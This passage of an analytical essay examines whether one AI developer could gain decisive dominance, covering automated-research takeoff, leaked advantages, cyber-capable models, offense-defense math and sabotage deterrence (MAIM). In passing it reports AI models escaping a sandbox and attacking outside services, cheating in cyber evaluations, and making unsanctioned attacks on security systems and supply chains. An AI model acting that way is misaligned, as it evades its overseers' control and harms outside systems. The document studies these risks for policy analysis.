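where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative and K stays at 1, Y can never rise above 2^(−1/ρ), however many researchers the laboratory adds and however clever they are. The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, pointed to an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. That would limit progress to about six times its present speed.

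Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection and argues against it. Economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI progress at about 2 to 100 times today's speed. But these estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. They also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

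A more important reply is that better algorithms let the laboratory run more of the experiments it needs on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that a fixed stock of chips limits how many of those it can run. But for ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen. If the sceptic were right, software progress should have slowed, and it has not.

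The Forethought paper concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would put any limit on speed at no less than 32 times today's. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. (Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.) Its reply about experiments needing less compute is persuasive because it undermines the assumption that an essential input is fixed. Its other main reason is that a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible. That judgement rests on talking to researchers and thinking about what abundant AI labour could do, and the paper acknowledges that a sceptic can disagree.

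Direct evidence has not resolved the dispute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well labour and computing power substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A laboratory could learn more by giving its research teams random computing budgets and comparing their results, one of the experiments proposed in the Effective Altruism Forum post.

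### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The loop can start without full automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a small gain in AI capability now speeds up AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive, progress would accelerate even without more staff or chips. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% per point.

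A developer could gain a good deal from automated research without an intelligence explosion. With the loop at 60% of the threshold, each gain in capability leads to a further gain 60% as large, which leads to another 36% as large as the original, and so on. The total comes to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original gain, and at 90% of the threshold it would be ten times.

The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. METR, which measures AI capabilities and employs two of the authors, calls the calibration "very loose" in a note on their paper (METR, 2026). Those two authors say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

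In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The policy institute IFP found some evidence for their claim that full automation was close, but much less evidence about how much it would speed up progress. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. A simple forecast by METR predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

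Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. Anthropic also found that its models beat people at speeding up AI training when both had the same time limit. These results show that AI can do parts of the research well, but they cover only a few tasks, which Anthropic chose and reported on itself.

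Overall progress is a better test, but measurements of it conflict. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models have moved AI capabilities onto a steeper trend. IFP reports that Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch's result deserves more weight because Epoch does not sell the models, but the lack of a measured speed-up does not prove that the loop is still weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which the loop can start amplifying itself before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid without this amplification.

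This gives the leader an advantage in information as well as in capability. A company can see how much of its research is done by AI and how many chips it devotes to that work. Outsiders have less to go on, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. Rivals who watched only published test scores might not learn of a takeoff until some months after it began.

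An acceleration may also fade. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI research but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and chips to a problem produces more waste and repetition. Cunningham and colleagues model a more specific mechanism. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Progress comes in a spurt and then depends on the process they cannot improve, which gives rivals time to catch up.

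### What a four-month lead would be worth

A developer with a four-month lead could extend it to forty months by automating its research first, if automation makes research ten times as fast. In the four months before the follower also automates, the leader does forty months of ordinary research and the follower does four. The follower started four months behind, so it is then forty months behind. If software efficiency ordinarily triples each year, the leader's software is about 39 times as efficient as the follower's.

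The bottleneck that could prevent an intelligence explosion might still allow a large lead. The example assumes only that research runs at a steady ten times the old speed, without needing an intelligence explosion. If the speedup were limited to six times, as the manufacturing estimate implies, four months would be worth two years of research at the old speed. With a limit of two times, the lowest on Forethought's list, they would be worth eight months.

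Forty months of research would yield less than forty months of AI progress, however, because much past progress came from larger training runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computing power used in leading training runs grew about 4.5 times a year, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about three a year. On a logarithmic scale, software contributed about 42% of the combined growth. Automated researchers can't build data centres ten times as fast, so the leader would be forty months ahead in software but still only four months ahead in hardware. The combined lead is about 19 months at the old rate of progress. Counting improvements made after pretraining, which Anthropic informally estimated as another factor of three a year, raises it to about 25 months.

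The lead might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, mathematics and programming. A developer years ahead at these might be only slightly ahead at running a factory or planning a military campaign. Its algorithms would improve quickly, because the software loop needs only skills that are easy to check, but a decisive strategic advantage probably also needs industrial or military skills.

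The follower is still only four months behind in calendar time, so a leader that wants to dominate has four months to act or find a way to extend its lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests some ways a company might extend its lead. It could buy up most of the world's AI chips, since better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip and attract more investors. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals.

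### What leaks out

Rivals don't have to repeat all of the leader's research. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power on an answer, and Forethought thinks this alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods to make its R1 model. When a developer sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on its answers. They can also send spies, hire away staff or steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

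If leaks pass on half of the leader's advantage, the forty-month lead in the example shrinks to twenty, and the leader's software is about 6 times as efficient as the follower's instead of 39 times. But a leak often passes on everything after a delay. If the follower can copy each discovery one month after the leader makes it, the leader stays ten months ahead, because it does ten months of research in that month. When people did the research, the same delay gave a lead of only one month. Stealing the latest weights would briefly close the whole software gap, but the leader would keep improving its own copy, and the thief would need enough chips to do the same.

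Automation could also change the delay. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI does the research. No human would know the important secrets, so nobody could sell them or take them to a new job, and stopping AI systems from leaking would be much easier than stopping everyone in an entire industry. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very severe trade embargo.

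The first part is plausible, since a laboratory with no human researchers cannot lose them to a rival. The confidence about controlling AI is harder to accept after July 2026, when several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape an internal sandbox, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Those models did not pass research secrets to a rival, but a company that cannot contain its AI systems cannot be sure its discoveries will stay secret.

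AI could also make copying faster. If a follower that once took four months to reconstruct a discovery from a few hints can use AI to do it ten times as fast, the delay shrinks to about twelve days. A leader whose research is also ten times as fast does four months of ordinary research in those twelve days, so it is no further ahead than it was before automation. AI enlarges the lead only if it speeds up discovery more than copying.

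A leader that stops selling its best models also gives up revenue it would have spent on chips. When the race is close, each company is reluctant to lose customers to the others. Forethought expects this competition to spread American AI technology abroad even if the government would rather keep it at home.

This is a problem for the first premise of the sole-developer argument, that rivals cannot undo the leader's advantage. A monopolist could protect such a lead more easily, because it has no competitor to take the customers it turns away. The premise is therefore more plausible once there is a sole developer than during the race that is supposed to produce one.

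### Dominance without a fast takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a soft, or gradual, takeoff could lead to a decisive strategic advantage. The four-month example partly supports him, because a steady speed-up in research was enough to produce a large lead. But a gradual takeoff also gives rivals more time to copy the leader or join forces, and governments more time to intervene. To become dominant, the leader would have to stay ahead despite all three.

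Forethought explores a route through economic growth. Today output grows roughly exponentially, so two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Once AI and robots can do any work, a country could invest its output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output to invest. If this made larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, a lead would widen by itself. In Forethought's simple model an economy that starts at size Y₀ has reached

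Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

by time t, where k sets the pace. Take a bloc of countries with 60% of world output, and treat everyone else as a second bloc with 40%. By the time the larger bloc has doubled its output, it has 67% of the total. It has 86% when its economy is ten times its original size and 98% when it is a hundred times that size. Nobody has attacked anyone or broken an international rule.

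The bloc has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the remaining countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States produces about 25%, but Forethought thinks an AI lead could raise that to around 70%, by analogy with Britain in the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would still be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. A government might accept a sharp temporary fall in output if its economy would soon be doubling every year.

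Blocking the spread of technology would be harder. The most profitable use of American AI would often be to direct workers and machines in other countries. If a German company used it to learn how to build better robots in its existing factories, the robots and the means of making more would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such an alliance would include several governments and perhaps several AI developers, so it would not be a single developer.

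A feedback loop through the whole economy would probably also take years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Rivals could copy a great deal in that time, and they would probably see the factories being built.

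They could also threaten force, which Forethought deliberately leaves out of its analysis. Even a bloc with 98% of world output might have as little power over a nuclear-armed country outside it as the United States has over North Korea. The exception would be if the bloc could use its wealth to develop a disarming strike or missile defence, which has not been feasible so far.

For a single company, the economic route is harder still. Forethought imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought first estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do any work. At that rate, the monopoly would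 have to last more than eight and a half years, even if everyone else stopped building. Forethought later considered faster doubling more plausible, because AI would be much more capable after a software explosion. But the company's own government would have strong security reasons to intervene well before the company overtook the rest of the world, since the same factories could produce weapons.

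## Cyber-capable models and the balance of attack and defence

A developer could try to dominate its rivals with a cyberattack, which can be over in days and is easier to hide than building factories. Factories would take years, and governments would notice. In 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, and both companies kept the models' strongest hacking capabilities from most customers. The two models offer a way to test the claim that advanced AI favours the attacker.

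Some people who say that cyber-capable models favour attack mean that attacking takes fewer resources than defending. This could support the first premise of the sole-developer argument, that rivals cannot undo the leader's advantage, because the leader could quickly use its better AI to damage them. But this protects the lead only while the leader alone can attack so easily, since rivals with the same ability can steal the leader's model weights.

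Others mean that a first strike can disarm a rival. The fourth premise, that the loser cannot retaliate, depends on this. But even where attack is cheap, a first strike may not be able to disarm a rival, as was the case with nuclear arsenals.

Another worry is that AI will let small groups do mass harm. The premises about racing don't depend on this worry. It is a reason to limit what anyone can obtain, including a sole developer's customers. If one company owned the only advanced model and sold full access to everybody, a terrorist could buy access as easily as if ten companies were competing.

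### Attacks on simulated networks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model normally gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes).

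| Model | Date in 2026 | Full takeovers | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. On a separate set of short tasks, AISI measured the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the two April models exceeded that trend.

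These networks had no defenders watching them, and the tests did not penalise models for setting off alarms. The results therefore show how far an AI attacker gets when nobody resists, which is only part of the evidence needed to judge the balance between attack and defence. The scores also need some caution, because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

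The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, set Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware products without planting any flaws. Astra solved 86 and OpenAI's previous model solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved none at the hardest level and did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's own account, in *Path to Astra* (2026), is more alarming. The company rates Astra "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra broke through the protections of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI and Irregular may be using "hardened" differently. Either way, attacking one browser or operating system is much easier than attacking every system a country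 needs in order to retaliate.

An attacker hoping to disarm a nuclear power would also need the flaws it had collected to stay unfixed until it struck, and defenders can fix them without knowing that anyone planned to use them. Governments may have stronger tools than they have disclosed, but the public results from 2026 give the fourth premise little support.

### What defenders gained from early access

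Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. The company gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It explained in a progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

OpenAI restricted one ability rather than the whole model. In August it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical rating, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). When it released Astra in September, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched a newer Mythos model for selected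 organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

Restrictions on customers do not help if a model attacks somebody unprompted, a danger that a sole developer would face too. OpenAI ran tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI's previous model tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But four weeks later AISI reported that in its simulations Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

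Early access helped defenders find flaws. Within about a month, the Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of the 423 to Mythos Preview. Its engineers also saw the model repeatedly try one type of attack that an earlier change to the browser's design had made impossible, and this pleased them more than the fixes did.

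Fixing flaws was much harder for open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The count of 75 was early, since the usual disclosure deadline is 90 days, and it probably missed some patches. But Anthropic also thought it reflected a shortage of people to do the work. Mozilla had needed more than 100 contributors for its fixes.

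### When more investment favours the defender

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), the AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the balance can shift towards attackers at first and defenders later. Software flaws are one of their main examples.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have a probability q of finding any one of them. If the defender patches everything it finds, the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which on average number

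100q(1 − q).

When both sides search badly, the attacker finds few flaws. As both improve, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has missed, up to a peak of 25 when q is 50%. After that, the number falls because the defender misses so few flaws that the attacker's better search can't make up for it.

This assumes that the defender patches each flaw it finds before anyone exploits it. If the defender patches only a share f of those flaws in time, the attacker can use 100q(1 − fq) flaws. The last column of the table sets f at 14%, the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by late May.

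| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | If they patch 90% | If they patch 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 46 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 79 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 85 |

Better AI on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless defenders find vulnerabilities and patch more than half of them in time. The same model could therefore make a browser with a well-staffed security team safer and a poorly maintained open-source library more dangerous.

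Giving defenders the better model first also changes the result. If defenders find 90% of flaws and patch everything they find, while attackers still find 50%, attackers have 5 usable flaws instead of 25. The number rises to 9 when attackers get the same model, but it stays below the peak.

A single remaining flaw can be enough to break into a badly designed system. Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine flaws. If an attack needs an open flaw in each of three layers, and each layer independently has such a flaw 10% of the time, the attack is possible 0.1% of the time.

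The example also treats the number of flaws as fixed. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, calls them "finite" and thinks defenders can find them all. But Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes, concludes from AISI's results that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for it to search, defenders have to spend more on searching than attackers do. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* supports the premise, since models kept getting further with more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

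Holley is more likely to be right about a finished program, and Breunig about one that changes every week, because new code brings new flaws. But a developer can scan new code before releasing it, while attackers of closed software usually have to wait for the release. Mozilla plans to scan each change as programmers submit it. So attack is not always cheaper than defence, even with the models of 2026. Attackers have the largest advantage in the first months after a jump in capability, and in old systems that nobody maintains.

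### How long the head start lasts

Defenders keep their head start only until attackers can get a similar model. Open-weight models are the easiest to get, because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it privately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

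AISI measured the gap by comparing each open model's release date with that of the closed model that performed most like it. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gave more weight to the short tasks because it had many more of them. It also thought its tests might slightly understate the open models' abilities, since it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

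At the February doubling rate, a lead of four to seven months means the leader's model can handle hacking tasks about two to three times as long as the follower's can. The follower's model is cheaper to run, which partly makes up for this. One full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

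AISI cautioned that open models might not reproduce the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. The first evidence came the same month, from tests of the Beijing company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 took over the simulated network once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But in 41 tasks that involved turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

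GPT-5.5, from another leading company, reached a similar level to Mythos Preview even sooner, within a month, and AISI thinks hacking skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer therefore cannot keep rivals from acquiring these skills just by guarding its security research.

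A leader also has to choose whether to use its head start to help everyone patch their software or to keep the flaws it finds secret for an attack. Patching removes flaws it could have used against rivals, but secrecy leaves its own country's systems exposed, and rivals with similar models will find many of the same flaws within months. So far both companies have chosen to help defenders, which makes the internet safer but doesn't help a leader dominate its rivals.

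A developer with a real monopoly could give defenders years to prepare, because there would be no other developer to copy its abilities. Several developers could provide the same delay by agreeing not to release cyber-capable models until defenders were ready, provided nobody else released one. In either case, a single open-weight release would end the delay, because nobody can recall the copies.

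### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom examines the danger from small groups in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home from common materials. Some people would have used them, and cities might not have survived.

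Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes or solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He regarded the hypothesis as an open question but thought nobody should be confident that it was false.

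He also describes a vulnerability in which powerful states might attack one another if a disarming strike became possible, even though none wanted a war. His remedy is global governance strong enough to keep states from fighting. For weapons that anyone can make, his remedy is preventive policing that stops almost every attempt, which might require constant surveillance of everybody. He says the hypothesis should affect how people weigh the risks and benefits of such surveillance and of a world with a single dominant power.

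Critics object mainly to those remedies. A state able to watch everyone could become a permanent tyranny, as Bostrom acknowledged. A thought experiment about an urn also cannot establish how likely a black ball is. So far, few people have had both the wish to kill on a vast scale and the competence to do it. Bostrom could reply that AI might supply the competence. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and giving even 1% of them the means would create 80 threats.

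New technology can also protect people from older technology, as when Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox for its developers to fix. If defenders can act quickly, the right response to a dangerous capability may be to give it to them first, which does not require monitoring everyone.

Having fewer developers would help in one respect, by making it less likely that a dangerous model leaks. If each developer had a 5% chance a year of letting one leak, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 23% with five developers and 5% with one. This favours a small number of careful developers, but it does not show that there must be only one. It also assumes that someone can stop everyone else from building similar models.

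### Biology

Biological weapons are closer to Bostrom's example than hacking is, because they could kill very large numbers of people. AISI has found that leading models far outperform experts with PhDs on written biology questions, but notes that this knowledge is not enough to match the laboratory support those experts provide.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site tested how much AI helps in practice. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either.

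Only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It is evidence against a large benefit to beginners from the models available in the summer of 2025, when it took place, but it cannot rule out a large benefit from the models of late 2026. It also provides little evidence about what trained biologists could do with AI.

If such a benefit appears, defenders will have less time to respond than they have with software. A company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months to develop, make and distribute. That strengthens the case for limits on dangerous biological capabilities, which would have to cover open-weight models too. In October AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but further training might undo it.

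## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage

The hacking tools that might help a leader dominate its rivals could also help the rivals stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a plan for stability on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They therefore expect other states to disable the project before it was finished, and fear of this to keep any state from trying.

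*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, for deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it. The paper accepts the first premise of the sole-developer argument, that a large enough lead in AI would be permanent, but still concludes that several developers can coexist without a treaty. It also argues against what it calls a monopoly strategy.

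The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens an attack before a project is complete, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not very encouraging, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and the strikes ended inspections.

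### From espionage to air strikes

States would begin with mild measures and escalate if the rival continued. The next table adds examples and obstacles, mostly from two critical essays. David Abecassis wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for a series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reviewed the whole debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

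| Step | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watching a laboratory or stealing its model weights | Does not stop the project |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run or cutting fibre-optic cables | Developers can restart from an earlier saved copy |
| Open cyberattack | Destroying hardware with malicious code | Stuxnet, a computer worm, probably hit only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach |
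| Strikes on data centres | Missiles or drones | The target might mistake a Chinese long-range missile for a nuclear one |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | War between nuclear powers |

Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating. States would explain in advance which steps they might take and why, and keep discussing which AI projects they would find intolerable. They would build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would let each other inspect projects, and they would avoid protecting their own data centres so heavily that rivals could not disable them.

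Delaney's list of policies for supporters of MAIM includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rival states can still see what a developer is doing. This conflicts with keeping dangerous models away from thieves. Security can be strong enough to stop criminals without stopping a major intelligence agency, but a developer would have to judge that level well.

The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only if rivals can detect the bid in time and delay it long enough. The bidder must also believe its rivals will act, and both sides must know what counts as a bid.

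### Seeing a bid in time

Today's largest AI projects are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that lax security at most laboratories leaves them open to state spies. They also note that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

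A project that advances through software gives outsiders less to see. A company can move its chips from serving customers to automated research without changing anything a satellite could photograph, so its rivals would need a source inside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Even an inside source might not be enough, because, as the MIRI essay notes, developers themselves have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. Beijing might therefore dismiss even excellent intelligence about an American project.

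A bigger problem is that AI projects may become too dispersed or too small to detect. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a superintelligence project would be extremely hard to keep secret today, but concede that this could change if developers learned to train models across many sites, or if better algorithms made training runs much smaller. A reader of Delaney's review notes that if the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a billion-dollar training run will cost about $4 million after five years. Many organisations could hide a project of that size. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

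### How long a delay must last

Sabotage rarely ends an AI project. In two tabletop exercises that the MIRI essay describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects kept advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even air strikes stopped AI development.

To prevent a monopoly, however, an attack only has to stop the leader's research for the length of its head start. Suppose the follower is six months behind on the same path. The leader automates its research on 1 January, does ten months' worth in the first month, then loses its data centres to an attack on 1 February. The follower automates on 1 July and has caught up by 1 August. A six-month stoppage cancels a six-month lead however fast the leader was moving, provided the attack comes before the leader can use its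 advantage.

If the aim is to stop one state from dominating, the objection that sabotage only delays a project is less damaging than it looks. But in July the follower would be making the same kind of bid it had punished in February, and the leader would have a strong reason to strike back. If the two delayed each other equally, the original gap would remain. Nothing in this sequence would make either state stop racing.

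A dispersed project is also harder to stop for six months. If such a project needs twelve months of computing, an attack that destroys 11% of its chips extends this to about thirteen and a half months. Destroying 90% extends it to ten years if software efficiency stays constant, but to only 27 months if efficiency triples every year, even without replacement chips.

Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts that anyone could manage such destruction. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chains for the best AI chips are easier targets, because they are fragile and powerful states could block them for months or years. This would hurt a project that still needs larger data centres much more than one that was improving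 its software on chips it already had.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

States are most willing to take the steps that delay a project least. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and cyber forces routinely prepare attacks on it. States are less willing to strike data centres. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. One reader of Delaney's review put the chance that China would take the milder steps at about 95%, and the chance that it would launch direct strikes at 20%.

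Officials' beliefs about AI would affect how far they went. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about an emergency over artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that bypassed the US government's usual procedures. Threats might therefore become believable only after leaders accept that being first brings a lasting advantage, when they also feel they have little time to check what a rival is doing.

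Both sides also need to know which activities would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at large fleets of AI systems that do AI research without human help. But a laboratory might approach that line gradually, letting AI do half of its research, then 70%, then 90%, much as Iran raised its uranium enrichment in steps. According to the MIRI essay, a developer might also approach the line unintentionally, since a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too.

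Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would lead to a nuclear response. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but everyone would notice if the grid went down. A company could automate the last tenth of its research without any outsider knowing.

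Inspections would help states detect violations, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could threaten sabotage to obtain inspections. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. Abecassis would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would also delay many of the benefits of AI.

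Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that the measures they propose would reduce them. They are right that states might attack each other's projects even without a doctrine of sabotage. But such a doctrine also gives each side a reason to prepare attacks early, and the other side may discover the preparations.

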